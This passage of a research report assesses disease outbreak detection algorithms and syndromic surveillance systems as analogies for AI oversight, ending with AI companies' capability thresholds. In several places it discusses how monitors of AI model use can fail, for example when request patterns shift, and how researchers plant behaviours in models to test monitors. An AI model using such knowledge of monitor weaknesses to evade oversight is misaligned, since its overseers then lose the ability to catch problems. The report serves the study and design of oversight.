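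C2 reduces this contamination by leaving the two most recent days out of the baseline. It needs nine earlier days of data, so in the example it starts on day 10, when it falls just short of an alarm, and it signals on day 11. The right gap depends on how fast the disease spreads. For example, *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, which concerns a pig virus, tried a gap of four weeks. C2 also misses a rise that is slow enough. If the fever count climbs by only one patient a day, C2 settles at 6/2.16, or 2.78, and never reaches its alarm level.

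C3 takes the amount by which C2 exceeds 1 on each of the last three days and signals if the three amounts add up to more than 2. In the one-patient-a-day example, the amounts on days 10, 11 and 12 are 0.39, 0.76 and 1.21, which add up to 2.36, so C3 signals on day 12, when the department has 25 patients. C3 also raises more false alarms, because three moderately busy days in a row are enough to set it off.

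Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, tested the algorithms C1, C2 and C3, which they describe as mild, medium and ultra, on artificial counts with artificial outbreaks. C1 detected 60 percent of the outbreaks, C2 71 percent and C3 82 percent. Specificity was about 97 percent for C1 and C2, and 95 percent for C3.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, takes the idea behind C3 further by keeping a running total with no three-day limit. Each day's total is:

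S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Here z is the day's excess over the expected count, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. On normal days the total falls back towards zero. If the fever count rises from 20 to a steady 23, which is 1.39 standard deviations above normal, C1 would not signal. The CUSUM would grow by 0.89 a day, so with an alarm level of 4 it would signal on the fifth day.

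This works only if the expected count is right. If it is slightly too low, a small false excess is added to the total every day. Bédubourg and Le Strat ran four versions of the CUSUM at standard settings on artificial weekly data. These detected between 77 and 84 percent of outbreaks, but raised alarms in 40 to 44 percent of the weeks without one. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, estimated the expected count more carefully, using the day of the week, holidays and recent trends. When they held specificity at 95 percent, their CUSUM detected less than 2 percent of the injected outbreaks.

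### Surveillance against clinicians in a simulated anthrax attack

Most simulations compare one surveillance algorithm with another. But *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) compared surveillance with the older method, in which a doctor diagnoses the first case. Hospitals routinely culture the blood of seriously ill patients, and a culture can identify anthrax even if nobody suspects it. The blood culture closely resembles a tripwire because it is a defined test with a clear meaning, and many health departments have a protocol ready for a positive result.

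The simulation had four parts. The first used weather and terrain to calculate how airborne spores would spread from a single point, and the second calculated who would become infected. The third moved each infected person through an incubation period, an early stage with mild symptoms and a severe stage. The last determined whether and when each person saw a doctor, and whether the doctor ordered a blood culture. Buckeridge and colleagues set the chance of a culture at 1 to 1.5 percent for a visit in the early stage and 90 to 95 percent for one in the severe stage. They varied these and other uncertain figures around their best estimates. Surveillance could therefore draw on many early visits from which an individual doctor would learn little.

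The study simulated 1,000 attacks at each of three sizes and added the resulting visits, starting on a random date in 2003, to real records from 17 clinics around Norfolk, Virginia. The surveillance algorithm forecast each day's respiratory visits and applied a CUSUM (cumulative sum) to the forecast errors. The study counted an attack as detected by clinicians when the first blood culture came back positive.

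| | Large attack | Medium attack | Small attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number infected | 49,000 | 31,000 | 15,000 |
| Clinicians: average days to detection | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| **One false alarm every 10 days** | | | |
| Attacks that surveillance detected | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Average days to detection | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Surveillance came first | 59% | 55% | 51% |
| **One false alarm every 40 days** | | | |
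| Attacks that surveillance detected | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| Average days to detection | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Surveillance came first | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Clinicians eventually found every attack, so the purpose of surveillance was to find them sooner. At one false alarm every 10 days, surveillance detected the attack before clinicians did in a little over half of the simulations and gained about a day on average. At one every 40 days, it was first in about a quarter, and the average gain fell to about eight hours. Sensitivity for the large attack barely changed, from 100 to 98 percent, so a department that looked only at sensitivity would miss most of the loss, which was in speed.

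Part of the lead is probably luck. At the higher alarm rate, surveillance signalled on the day of the release in at least a tenth of the simulations, when almost no victims would have been ill. Those signals were almost certainly false alarms that happened to fall on the right day, as expected from a system that raises a false alarm every 10 days.

Buckeridge and colleagues cite estimates that even one day's delay in treatment after an anthrax attack can lead to thousands of deaths. But the department also has to investigate about 36 false alarms a year. That may be tolerable if an epidemiologist can rule each one out from a desk, but may not be if each requires visits to several hospitals. Some departments routinely waited a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel out the entire average gain.

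Buckeridge and colleagues acknowledge that anthrax may be the worst case for surveillance, because a routine test identifies it. Clinicians would take longer to diagnose a disease without such a test, so surveillance would help more. By the same reasoning, monitoring an AI model's use may add least where evaluators already have a good test for the capability.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Jackson and colleagues tested a much wider range of outbreaks, without modelling how people became infected. They took the shapes of five historical outbreaks, including an airborne release of anthrax and epidemics of Ebola and measles, and stretched or compressed them to last between 1 and 32 days. They gave each one a total of between 5 and 50 patients, which produced 310 outbreak signals. They added each signal to four real series of counts from emergency departments in the Seattle area, which averaged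 60, 35, 10 and 2 patients a day, and repeated the test from 183 starting dates in 2004. They ran six algorithms, each set to raise an alarm on one day in 100, on the resulting 226,920 data sets.

The best algorithm was a regression model that used three years of data to predict each day's count from the weekday, the month, holidays and the long-term trend. It detected 54 percent of the outbreaks. Two moving averages that give more weight to recent days detected 45 and 41 percent, C2 detected 39 percent, C3 36 percent and C1 34 percent. The regression detected 85 percent of outbreaks when the background averaged 2 patients a day, but only 28 percent when it averaged 60.

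In the series with an average of 35 patients a day, the regression detected a one-day doubling, or 35 extra patients, 84 percent of the time. When those extra patients arrived over two days, sensitivity fell to between 55 and 74 percent, depending on the shape of the outbreak. The regression detected a one-day surge of 20 extra patients less than half the time. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were reliable only for large, sudden surges, which an alert doctor or an epidemiologist looking at a graph would probably notice anyway. This is a serious objection to using them for early warning, because a department buys the software to find what its staff would miss.

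Long outbreaks also made the algorithms look better than they were, because the study counted any alert during an outbreak as a detection. If unrelated alerts occur independently at an average rate of one every 100 days, a 32-day outbreak has a 28 percent chance of coinciding with at least one.

These figures are much lower than the 60 to 82 percent that Hutwagner and colleagues measured for C1, C2 and C3, partly because Hutwagner's team allowed roughly three to five times as many false alarms. Hutwagner and colleagues also found that algorithms with a week of baseline data did as well as those that need five years, but they compared each one at its own false alarm rate. In the other study, which fixed the alert rate, the algorithm with three years of history was clearly better on counts with strong weekly and seasonal patterns.

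The clearest measurement of the tradeoff comes from a study of hepatitis A in Western Australia. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, added simulated outbreaks to real case reports and tested each algorithm at false alarm rates of about 5 percent and about 1 percent of days. The real reports contained only about one case every five days across the whole state. The table gives the results for 64 small, scattered outbreaks averaging eight cases each.

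| | Sensitivity at 5% | Average lag at 5% | Sensitivity at 1% | Average lag at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 96.9% | 3.0 days | 26.6% | 4.3 days |
| CUSUM with 14-day baseline | 96.9% | 3.9 days | 75.0% | 5.6 days |
| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 100% | 5.0 days | 93.8% | 7.3 days |

At the higher false alarm rate, C3 looks like the best choice because it detected nearly every outbreak and did so soonest. At the lower rate, it missed almost three-quarters of them. Its average lag of 4.3 days is again the shortest in the table, but that average includes only the outbreaks it detected. When Watkins and colleagues counted each missed outbreak as a lag of 28 days, the average rose to 21.7 days for C3 and only 8.6 for the hidden Markov model. With larger and more clustered outbreaks, C3's detection rate fell less steeply at the lower false alarm rate, from 93.5 to 41.9 percent, while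 the hidden Markov model's fell from 98.9 to 97.8 percent.

A hidden Markov model assumes that the thing it monitors is always in one of several conditions that can't be observed directly, in this case normal or epidemic. The model estimated the probability that a postcode area was in the epidemic condition from recent cases there and in neighbouring areas. C3 and the CUSUM did not use location, so a few cases close together counted for no more than the same number spread across the state. Watkins and colleagues designed the winning model themselves and tested it on one disease and one set of background data. They could not rule out that their simulated outbreaks favoured it.

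Still, their results suggest that the price of fewer false alarms depends heavily on the algorithm. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, found the same with much simpler changes. They held the alert rate at 1 percent and modified C2 in four ways:

- They lengthened the baseline from 7 days to 28, because a week of counts gives an unstable standard deviation.
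- They set a minimum standard deviation of 1. In a very quiet series the calculated value can be close to zero, and a single patient can then raise an alarm.
- They adjusted for the total number of visits, so that a generally busy day did not look like an outbreak.
- They compared weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends.

In data from US military clinics, sensitivity to extra patients on a single day doubled from 41 to 82 percent. In data from civilian emergency departments, it rose from 40 to 65 percent with the first three changes, then fell to 62 percent with the fourth. The military clinics were nearly empty at weekends, but the emergency departments were about equally busy all week, so separating weekdays from weekends in their data only moved the baseline further into the past.

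Better modelling can also improve one kind of performance while worsening another. Noufaily and colleagues compared algorithms used by the English and US public-health agencies on artificial series that imitated English data. Farrington Flexible, one of the English algorithms, had the highest average specificity, 98.1 percent, but was the least likely to detect a small outbreak. RAMMIE, another English algorithm, had a specificity of 95.3 percent and typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. The researchers had adapted Farrington Flexible from weekly to daily use by giving it seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise.

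Across the 21 algorithms that Bédubourg and Le Strat compared, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.7 to 59.9 percent of weeks, and the share of outbreaks detected ranged from 43 to 89 percent. The two algorithms with the fewest false alarms missed more than half of the outbreaks. Another algorithm, C3, detected 54 percent of outbreaks, but only 8.5 percent in the first week.

### Small outbreaks in busy data

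The least encouraging results come from tests health departments ran on their own systems. New York City's department tested six algorithms that look for rises over time, including C2 with two of the changes Tokars and colleagues proposed. Mathes and colleagues added simulated outbreaks, one at a time, to two years of the city's emergency records and held specificity at 95 percent. The best algorithm, which predicts each count from a weighted average of earlier counts, found 19 percent of the outbreaks. The modified C2 found 13 percent, and the algorithm the city was using at the time found 11 percent.

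The injected outbreaks were small on average, adding a mean of 6 to 20 patients a day to series that averaged 144 to 793. These mean additions were no more than about 15 percent of each series' standard deviation. The largest one-day additions were much bigger, between 86 and 343 patients depending on the series. Mathes and colleagues argued that modest outbreaks are more common in practice. They also tried four algorithms that search for clusters on a map, and the best found 3 percent. The difference between this and Watkins and colleagues' 94 percent is weak evidence of which team had the better algorithm, because eight cases of hepatitis A in a state that normally has one every five days are much easier to detect than 20 extra patients with a cough in New York.

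The Solomon Islands, a Pacific country of about 650,000 people, had run a simple syndromic surveillance system since 2011. Nurses at ten hospitals and clinics counted patients who had any of a few defined sets of symptoms and reported the totals every week. Craig, Joshua and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, tested the system's detection algorithm with 16 outbreak patterns, combining four sizes with four distributions over time. They inserted the simulated outbreaks at random points in the records and repeated this 500 times for each site and set of symptoms.

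| Increase in patients | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| 50% (small) | 11.8% |
| 100% (moderate) | 21.3% |
| 150% (large) | 27.5% |
| 200% (very large) | 40.5% |

The system missed most outbreaks even when they tripled the expected number of patients. It did best with very large outbreaks of diarrhoea, where the counts were fairly high and stable, and found 62 percent of them. The false alert rate was 10.8 percent. If that is a rate per weekly report, as seems likely, random alerts at the same rate would have caught a one-week outbreak almost as often as the system caught small outbreaks.

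When many other illnesses resemble the target disease, outbreaks are easier to detect if the level of those illnesses is steady. In *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak surveillance systems*, Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026) simulated measles in a population where other illnesses also caused fever and a rash. Those illnesses varied only at random from day to day in some simulations and came in epidemics, as rubella does, in others. A simulated health department tested some of the patients for measles and raised an alert when the average number of positive tests over a week passed a threshold. Arnold and colleagues scored the system by the average of its sensitivity and its positive predictive value.

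When illnesses other than measles occurred at a steady rate, a cheap rapid test that was wrong 10 or 15 percent of the time and a perfect test both scored about 90 percent. When the other illnesses came in waves and were at least four times as common as measles, the rapid test's score fell to 80 percent or less, while the perfect test still scored about 93 percent. Testing more patients did not help, because it also produced more false positives, which made a wave of rubella look like a wave of measles. A perfect test whose results took two weeks to arrive kept nearly all of its accuracy but delayed detection by about 12 days.

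AI companies should expect the second kind of background, because requests to a model change whenever the company releases a product, a school term begins or a new trick spreads among users. A monitor with a modest error rate might work well in a quiet month and then fail during such a change, and checking a larger share of conversations would not necessarily fix the problem.

### What an injected outbreak leaves out

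A simulation can measure sensitivity and lag, but the positive predictive value depends largely on how often the experimenters make outbreaks happen. Noufaily and colleagues reported values above 97 percent for every algorithm they scored on this measure, but noted that the figure was not very informative because they had put exactly one outbreak in each series. In the New York test, no algorithm reached 7 percent. A department needs the base rate of real outbreaks to estimate how many of its alarms will be real, and it can get that rate only from experience.

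Real outbreaks may also not resemble the injected ones. Hutwagner and colleagues said they did not know whether their results would hold for natural data, and the choice of simulated outbreak can reverse a finding. One-day outbreaks were the hardest to detect in their simulations but among the easiest in Jackson and colleagues', probably because that study spread a fixed number of patients more thinly over longer outbreaks. Injection also only adds patients, whereas Tokars and colleagues point out that a real crisis may also change the size of the population a hospital serves.

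The simulations end when the algorithm raises an alarm. Craig and colleagues also interviewed 34 people who ran or used the Solomon Islands system and found delays that no algorithm could remove. Some sites depended on a single nurse who also had patients to treat. It was unclear who had to act on a signal, and officials hesitated to commit scarce resources without laboratory proof, which could mean sending samples overseas and waiting up to three weeks. The staff still valued the system highly, partly because it helped them follow large outbreaks they already knew about, a benefit that simulations scoring only early detection do not measure.

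Repeated false alarms can also make staff lose trust in a system, as Axelsson warned about intrusion detection. Jackson and colleagues chose one alert in 100 days because they thought users would be less likely to follow up at the rates in earlier studies, which ranged from one every 20 days to about one a month. Their simulation could not test this judgment about human behaviour.

For open-ended surveillance, the most important limitation of these simulations is that they do not test detection of unexpected outbreaks. Researchers have to imagine an outbreak before they can inject it, and they normally add the extra patients to a category that the system already counts. In the anthrax simulation, most of the early patients went into the respiratory category, based on doctors' descriptions of earlier cases. The studies therefore measure how well an algorithm finds a rise in a series that someone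 has chosen to watch. They do not estimate how often a new disease would produce symptoms outside every category. Researchers who plant behaviours in AI models to test their monitors face the same difficulty.

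## Syndromic surveillance in real health departments

Researchers can also test a surveillance system on real outbreaks by comparing its alarms with outbreaks that doctors, laboratories or field investigators confirmed by other means. The results are mostly worse than in simulations. Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, reviewed 18 studies of outbreaks spread by drinking water, 12 using real data and six using simulations. Such outbreaks should suit the method because a contaminated supply can make many people ill quickly. Sensitivity was below 50 percent in every real-data study that reported it. The review reports sensitivity above 70 percent in the simulations, although two of the six included lower figures.

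Performance depended heavily on the data source. Monitoring sales of non-prescription drugs in San Francisco had a sensitivity of 4 to 14 percent. Monitoring calls to a Swedish health advice line had a sensitivity of 40 to 50 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, but this estimate rests on fewer than ten outbreaks. The worst result came from a study of emergency data in four European countries, where the proposed system detected one of 147 confirmed outbreaks.

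The most encouraging result comes from the Swedish town of Skellefteå, where contaminated water made about 18,500 people ill. Researchers later sorted calls to the advice line by water district and estimated that the pattern could have revealed the outbreak two and a half months sooner, limiting it to about 2,300 cases. They assumed that nobody would have fallen ill after detection. They also already knew that water was the cause, so they knew to sort the calls by water district.

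Getsova and Rangelova compared several kinds of system. For emergency-department data, they report a mean sensitivity of 47.34 percent and a mean specificity of 91.95 percent. The mean lead time across all data sources was 5.75 days. They warn that they neither pooled nor weighted the studies, which matters because the sensitivity figure equals the average of the midpoints of five very different results. One system detected all seasonal influenza and no seasonal adenovirus, so its midpoint of 50 percent describes neither disease. Another result ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the country and data source. A third, 44 percent, measures how well diagnostic codes identified individual patients with respiratory illness rather than how well a system detected outbreaks.

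Other reviews are more favourable but rest on similar evidence. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance*, a 2024 review of 29 studies, concluded that the method can be effective, though 24 percent of the studies were inconclusive. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of data that people generate without visiting a doctor, such as pharmacy sales, web searches and telephone calls. Most reported that signals appeared early, often by one to three weeks. But eight of the ten were purely retrospective, and none reported a positive predictive value.

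Only one of the ten studies reported a public-health response. A Japanese system that monitored absences from schools and nurseries prompted 70 calls about vomiting, diarrhoea or gastroenteritis, and the study credited the calls with preventing 67 clusters of illness. If a call counted as a success whenever no cluster followed it, every false alarm would also count as a success.

### Three years of alarms in New York City

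New York City's health department published one of the few evaluations that count both alarms and outbreaks. From November 2001, emergency departments sent the health department each patient's age, sex, postcode and main complaint every day. Software sorted the complaints into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, respiratory illness and "other", then looked for unusual numbers citywide and for clusters around a hospital or postcode. By August 2004, the system covered about 90 percent of the city's emergency visits.

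Balter, Weiss and colleagues, in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, reviewed all 236 signals for vomiting and diarrhoea over 33 months, 98 citywide and 138 local. In the same period, the city's health department investigated 49 outbreaks of gastrointestinal illness, each with more than ten patients. The surveillance system detected none of these outbreaks, and the department learned of all of them from other sources.

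Seventy-three of the citywide signals occurred during the annual epidemics of norovirus and rotavirus, two common causes of vomiting and diarrhoea. Staff judged that a rise in diarrhoea after the blackout of August 2003 was real, and issued a public warning about spoiled food. They did not link any other citywide signal, or any of the 138 local ones, to an outbreak.

The system's positive predictive value is therefore at least 31 percent if every signal during a norovirus or rotavirus season counts as correct, and zero if only local outbreaks count. The first signal of a season helps a department that expects norovirus every winter tell when the season has started, but dozens more in the same season are of little use.

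### One alarm in a thousand

England has a much larger system, with a formal procedure for deciding which alarms matter. In the mid-2010s, its software checked more than 12,000 series of counts each day, from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone advice service. With that many series, an alarm rate below 1 percent for each one still produced about 100 alarms a day.

An analyst first scored each alarm on its size, whether it had occurred recently, whether other data sources showed the same rise and whether it ran against the national trend. If the score was high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually looked at the season, the location, the patients' ages and the severity of their illness. The team then alerted public-health colleagues, kept monitoring the signal or took no action.

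*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) analysed the decisions on 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015. Epidemiologists issued alerts for 62 alarms and monitored another 380. Fewer than 600 alarms have scores from the second stage, so analysts dismissed more than 99 percent after the first stage.

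| System | Alarms | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, vomiting and diarrhoea, 33 months | 236 | 73 during seasonal epidemics, no local outbreaks found |
| England, all syndromes, just over two years | 67,505 | 62 alerts (0.09%), 380 monitored (0.56%) |
| Rural China, 15 months | 40 | 5 confirmed outbreaks (12.5%) |

The English figures count decisions, and an alert did not necessarily mean there was an outbreak. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that, for most alarms, nobody knew whether an outbreak was really happening.

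They also tried to automate the decisions. Their preferred classifier picked out 32 of the 62 alerts, and only 31 percent of the alarms it labelled as alerts matched the epidemiologists' decisions, probably because the experts used knowledge that the database did not contain, such as what other threats were current. Software could reasonably help train new analysts, but it would have missed nearly half of the cases that experienced staff thought important.

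The Chinese figures come from *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*, which covers health facilities, primary schools and pharmacies in two provinces. The 12.5 percent average combines very different results from the two provinces. In Hubei, all four signals came from one primary school and were real outbreaks. In Jiangxi, staff confirmed one of 36. The five outbreaks were two of chickenpox, two of influenza and one of mumps. County staff followed up 23 other signals and took preventive measures, whose effect the researchers could not measure.

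### What an investigation takes

In New York, an analyst and a doctor decided together how far to pursue each signal. For a citywide rise, they checked whether one or two hospitals accounted for it, then called those hospitals to ask whether staff had noticed anything unusual. For a local cluster, they first read the list of patients. If they were still worried, they requested the records for the first half of the current day. Only eight hospitals could send these electronically. The others photocopied their paper logbooks, blacked out the names and faxed the pages to the department, where staff coded each entry by hand.

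More serious signals could require staff to read medical charts, telephone patients or collect samples. Balter and colleagues found written records of only 20 investigations, about 8 percent of the signals. They give no total for staff hours, but one investigation took six weeks to produce test results. In February 2004, the system counted 1,803 patients with vomiting over two days, compared with an expected 1,487, along with a similar rise in diarrhoea. The department sent 20 sample kits to five clinics. Ten children's samples came back, many of them inadequate, and four tested positive for norovirus. By the time the department received the results, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested that norovirus was circulating.

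Most investigations elsewhere were shorter. *Measuring costs of data collection at village clinics by village doctors* describes eight signals from 56 Chinese clinics over 15 months. County staff dismissed five by telephone and visited the site for three, one of which was an influenza outbreak. At England's volume of alarms, though, even short checks take a lot of staff time. If each first assessment took five minutes, 100 alarms would occupy one analyst for more than eight hours. Around 2008, the median US health department with a syndromic surveillance system had one full-time post for assessing alerts and 0.6 of a post for technical maintenance.

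The published costs mostly cover building and running the computer systems. *Case Study of the Cost to Develop and Maintain a State Biosurveillance* reports that New York State spent about $6.8 million in total between 2000 and 2005 developing three systems, including syndromic surveillance and electronic laboratory reporting. Hardware and software accounted for only $200,000, and the rest paid for 11 staff. According to a presentation from the North Carolina Preparedness and Emergency Response Research Center, maintaining and improving the three systems later cost $1.8 million a year, for 11.5 posts. That figure excludes the disease and laboratory staff. A department would therefore have to add the cost of investigating alarms, which is the cost most sensitive to the false alarm rate.

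The three systems shared staff, so nobody can say exactly how much syndromic surveillance alone cost. A National Academies committee that examined US systems for detecting biological threats had the same problem nationally and concluded that the available data could not support a comprehensive cost analysis.

### Why doctors and laboratories often came first

In 36 of the 49 outbreaks that New York's system missed, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In two others, many of the patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients did go to the city's emergency departments, but some went to hospitals outside the system, some arrived over several days or weeks, and some came as a group that a nurse recorded under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not assign to any syndrome.

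When about 150 children at a grade school fell ill, 65 of them went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was not part of the surveillance system, so Balter and colleagues obtained its records and reran the analysis with them included. The software found six patients with diarrhoea from the school's postcode, against an expected 0.2. This was highly statistically significant, but 24 of the 138 local signals in the study ranked higher, and the health department would probably not have investigated it. The doctor had the advantage of seeing dozens of vomiting children from one school, whereas the software had split them between two syndromes and mixed them with adults.

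The department could have adjusted the software to catch this outbreak. When Balter and colleagues combined vomiting with diarrhoea, or looked only at children aged 5 to 17, the signal became much stronger. But they couldn't have known in advance which combination the next outbreak would need. Running the analysis for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have made it more sensitive to small outbreaks, but would also have added 296 signals a year to the existing 86 or so, more than quadrupling the work.

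Small outbreaks are harder to detect because only a minority of patients seek help, and there have to be enough of them to stand out. Two English simulations in Hyllestad and colleagues' review suggest that outbreaks of cryptosporidiosis, a parasitic disease that often spreads through water, are hard to detect below about 1,000 cases. In one of them, the chance of detection through telephone calls was 4 percent if one patient in 20 called and 72 percent if nine in ten did.

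Seasonal influenza meets this condition easily. Gerbier-Colomban, Potinet-Pagliaroli and Metzger (2014), in *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks*, tested 54 variants of the CDC's C1, C2 and C3 algorithms on records from a hospital in Lyon. Twenty-eight combinations of algorithm and data detected every influenza epidemic in nearly four years, but each also raised false alarms on 74 to 817 of the 1,094 non-epidemic days. The version with the best balance signalled an epidemic on average half a day after its official start. That could still help a hospital, because the official figures took several days to reach its staff.

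A large event may still produce a late signal if it grows slowly. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* describes a cluster of fever and influenza in the Bronx and northern Manhattan in November 2003. Chance alone would produce a cluster that strong only once every 2.7 years, yet it appeared 12 days into a gradual citywide rise.

Even after a correct alarm, a department usually needs laboratory tests to identify the cause before it can choose a vaccine or antibiotic, and patients have often gone home before anyone can take a sample. When the data looked ambiguous, New York's staff often waited to see whether the signal continued the next day, which used up some of the lead time.

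Surveillance through doctors and laboratories also has gaps, as the 1993 Milwaukee outbreak showed. *Cryptosporidium* in the water supply made an estimated 403,000 people ill. The disease was not on the predefined list that doctors had to report, the standard laboratory test for parasites did not check for it, and most patients with mild symptoms stayed at home. The health department discovered the outbreak when people reported widespread absences from work and school and heavy sales of diarrhoea medicine.

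### Google Flu Trends

A surveillance system needs a stable relationship between the signal and the illness. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated influenza activity from how many people searched for related terms. It was cheap and fast, and at first it followed doctors' reports closely. In the Lyon region, Gerbier-Colomban and colleagues found that searches rose and fell with consultations between 2007 and 2011. But during the 2009 pandemic, searches increased more than consultations did, as one would expect if frightened or curious people were searching as well as sick ones.

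In the 2012–13 season, Google's estimate of influenza in the United States reached about twice the level in the CDC's reports. The company stopped publishing estimates in 2015. Heavy news coverage and changes to Google's search engine had probably altered what people typed, so the same number of searches no longer implied the same amount of influenza. Outsiders could discover the error only because doctors and laboratories were still counting patients. Monitoring an AI model's users would require a similar independent check.

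The baselines of official systems also change. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 versions of England's surveillance systems and their data providers over 25 years. When a new telephone service replaced the old one in 2013, the team had to adjust its statistical baselines. Staff knew the date of this change and could look for its effects, but they find it harder to correct for gradual changes in how doctors record illness or where patients seek help.

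### News, rumours and informal reports

Syndromic surveillance looks for unexpected counts in categories chosen in advance. Event-based surveillance is more open-ended because it can pick up reports of something for which no category exists. It gathers unstructured reports from news media, laboratories, online discussions and members of the public, and people then decide which ones to verify.

ProMED-mail, an email service on which specialists share and comment on outbreak reports, supplied two famous examples of event-based surveillance. In February 2003, it published a question from a reader whose contact had heard in an online chat room for teachers that people were dying in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The disease turned out to be SARS. On 30 December 2019, the service circulated reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which turned out to be COVID-19. Both reports spread before anyone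 had identified the virus. The original observation in Wuhan came from doctors who, as Getsova and Rangelova recount, noticed a cluster of severe pneumonia that they could not explain. Event-based surveillance passed on what these doctors had noticed, so it depends on clinicians as much as traditional reporting does.

Famous successes don't show how many rumours were false or how many outbreaks produced no rumour. Systematic evidence is much scarcer. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a 2022 review, included two evaluations of ProMED-mail. One found it effective, and the other found a limited effect.

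A system for livestock herders in the Doolo zone of Ethiopia gives some idea of the workload. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* reports 916 signals from community reporting, of which 129 (14 percent) proved to be real events and 46 (5 percent) led to alerts. Another event-based channel produced only 62 signals, but 60 percent were real events and 18 percent led to alerts. These proportions are much better than England's, partly because a person has already judged each report worth making. The true share of real events in community reporting may be higher still, since staff completed follow-up on only 16 percent of its signals. That low rate is also a weakness, because an open-ended system is of little use if nobody has time to review what it collects.

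### Is it worth the money?

Critics of syndromic surveillance think health departments would find more outbreaks by strengthening their links with doctors and laboratories. Balter and colleagues argued that it should supplement such work and never replace it, and asked whether a theoretical gain in speed justified investigations that took staff away from other work. According to *Applying a New Model for Sharing Population Health Data*, some agencies were slow to adopt the method because they doubted it could detect outbreaks and were short of money and staff. Hyllestad and colleagues would put more emphasis on preventing contamination of drinking water.

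Defenders reply that early detection is only one purpose. Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019), in *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems*, give two others: following the course of a known event, and reassuring officials that a feared event is not making people ill. Many of these defenders built or ran the English systems and so have a stake in the answer, but they expect very few systems to detect the first small group of patients after a biological attack, particularly if symptoms vary. They also complain that researchers seldom publish what such systems cannot detect.

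There is fairly good evidence that syndromic surveillance can track known events. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, England's system identified early activity in deprived districts of Birmingham and then tracked the spread across the country. It has also measured the effects of heatwaves and air pollution, and the fall in gastroenteritis consultations after infants began receiving a rotavirus vaccine. In these uses, officials already know what is happening and want to know where, how fast and to whom, so the software doesn't need to discover anything. Even the critics in New York accepted that the system was useful for monitoring citywide epidemics, but they doubted that the information prevented much illness, because the main advice for norovirus is to wash hands and keep sick children at home.

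The reassurance provided by the absence of an alarm is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the system would have detected the problem. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that an event has made people ill. If a system with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent. With the same specificity but only 10 percent sensitivity, it falls only to 9.5 percent. New York's system detected none of 49 local outbreaks of vomiting and diarrhoea, which implies that the absence of an alarm was almost worthless as evidence that no such outbreak was occurring.

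The absence of a signal is much stronger evidence that nothing happened when the feared event is large and officials know where to look. After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, smoke drifted over much of south-east England, including parts of London. Analysts compared telephone calls and consultations for asthma and breathing difficulty in the affected areas with normal levels, and found no sign of widespread harm. Because they knew the date, the place and the likely symptoms, they had to examine only a handful of data series, rather than the thousands in a routine search. New York's staff had a similar advantage in March 2003, when they investigated signals and ruled out SARS (Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues, 2004, *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*). An AI company that checks its usage records after an outside warning has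 much the same advantage.

The defenders therefore have the better case on large events that somebody has already identified, while the critics have the better case on small outbreaks that are still unidentified. The claim that the same money would achieve more in clinics and laboratories remains plausible but untested, because none of these evaluations gave one health department extra surveillance and another extra doctors and compared what they found. The two budgets also partly overlap. England expanded its systems for the 2012 Olympics, mainly to detect incidents and provide reassurance during the Games, and then kept the larger budget. By 2024, according to Elliot and colleagues, the service was analysing more than 200,000 patient contacts and assessing over 50 unusual signals every working day. Part of the collaboration behind it also helped to standardise how emergency departments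 across England record patients' illnesses, which improved hospital records as well as surveillance data.

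## Fixed capability thresholds in use at AI companies

A company that uses tripwires tries to decide in advance what an alarm will mean, whereas health departments often had to work this out after the alarm went off. The company starts from a threat model (an account of how someone could cause severe harm with an AI model) and names the capability that would make the harm possible. It then needs a proxy test for the capability, a safety margin, someone to make the decision, and safeguards that follow from that decision.

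OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches a High threshold must have extra safeguards, and one that reaches a Critical threshold must have stronger safeguards, which apply during development as well as before release.

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the older document as the foundation. The company announced another revision in August 2026, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

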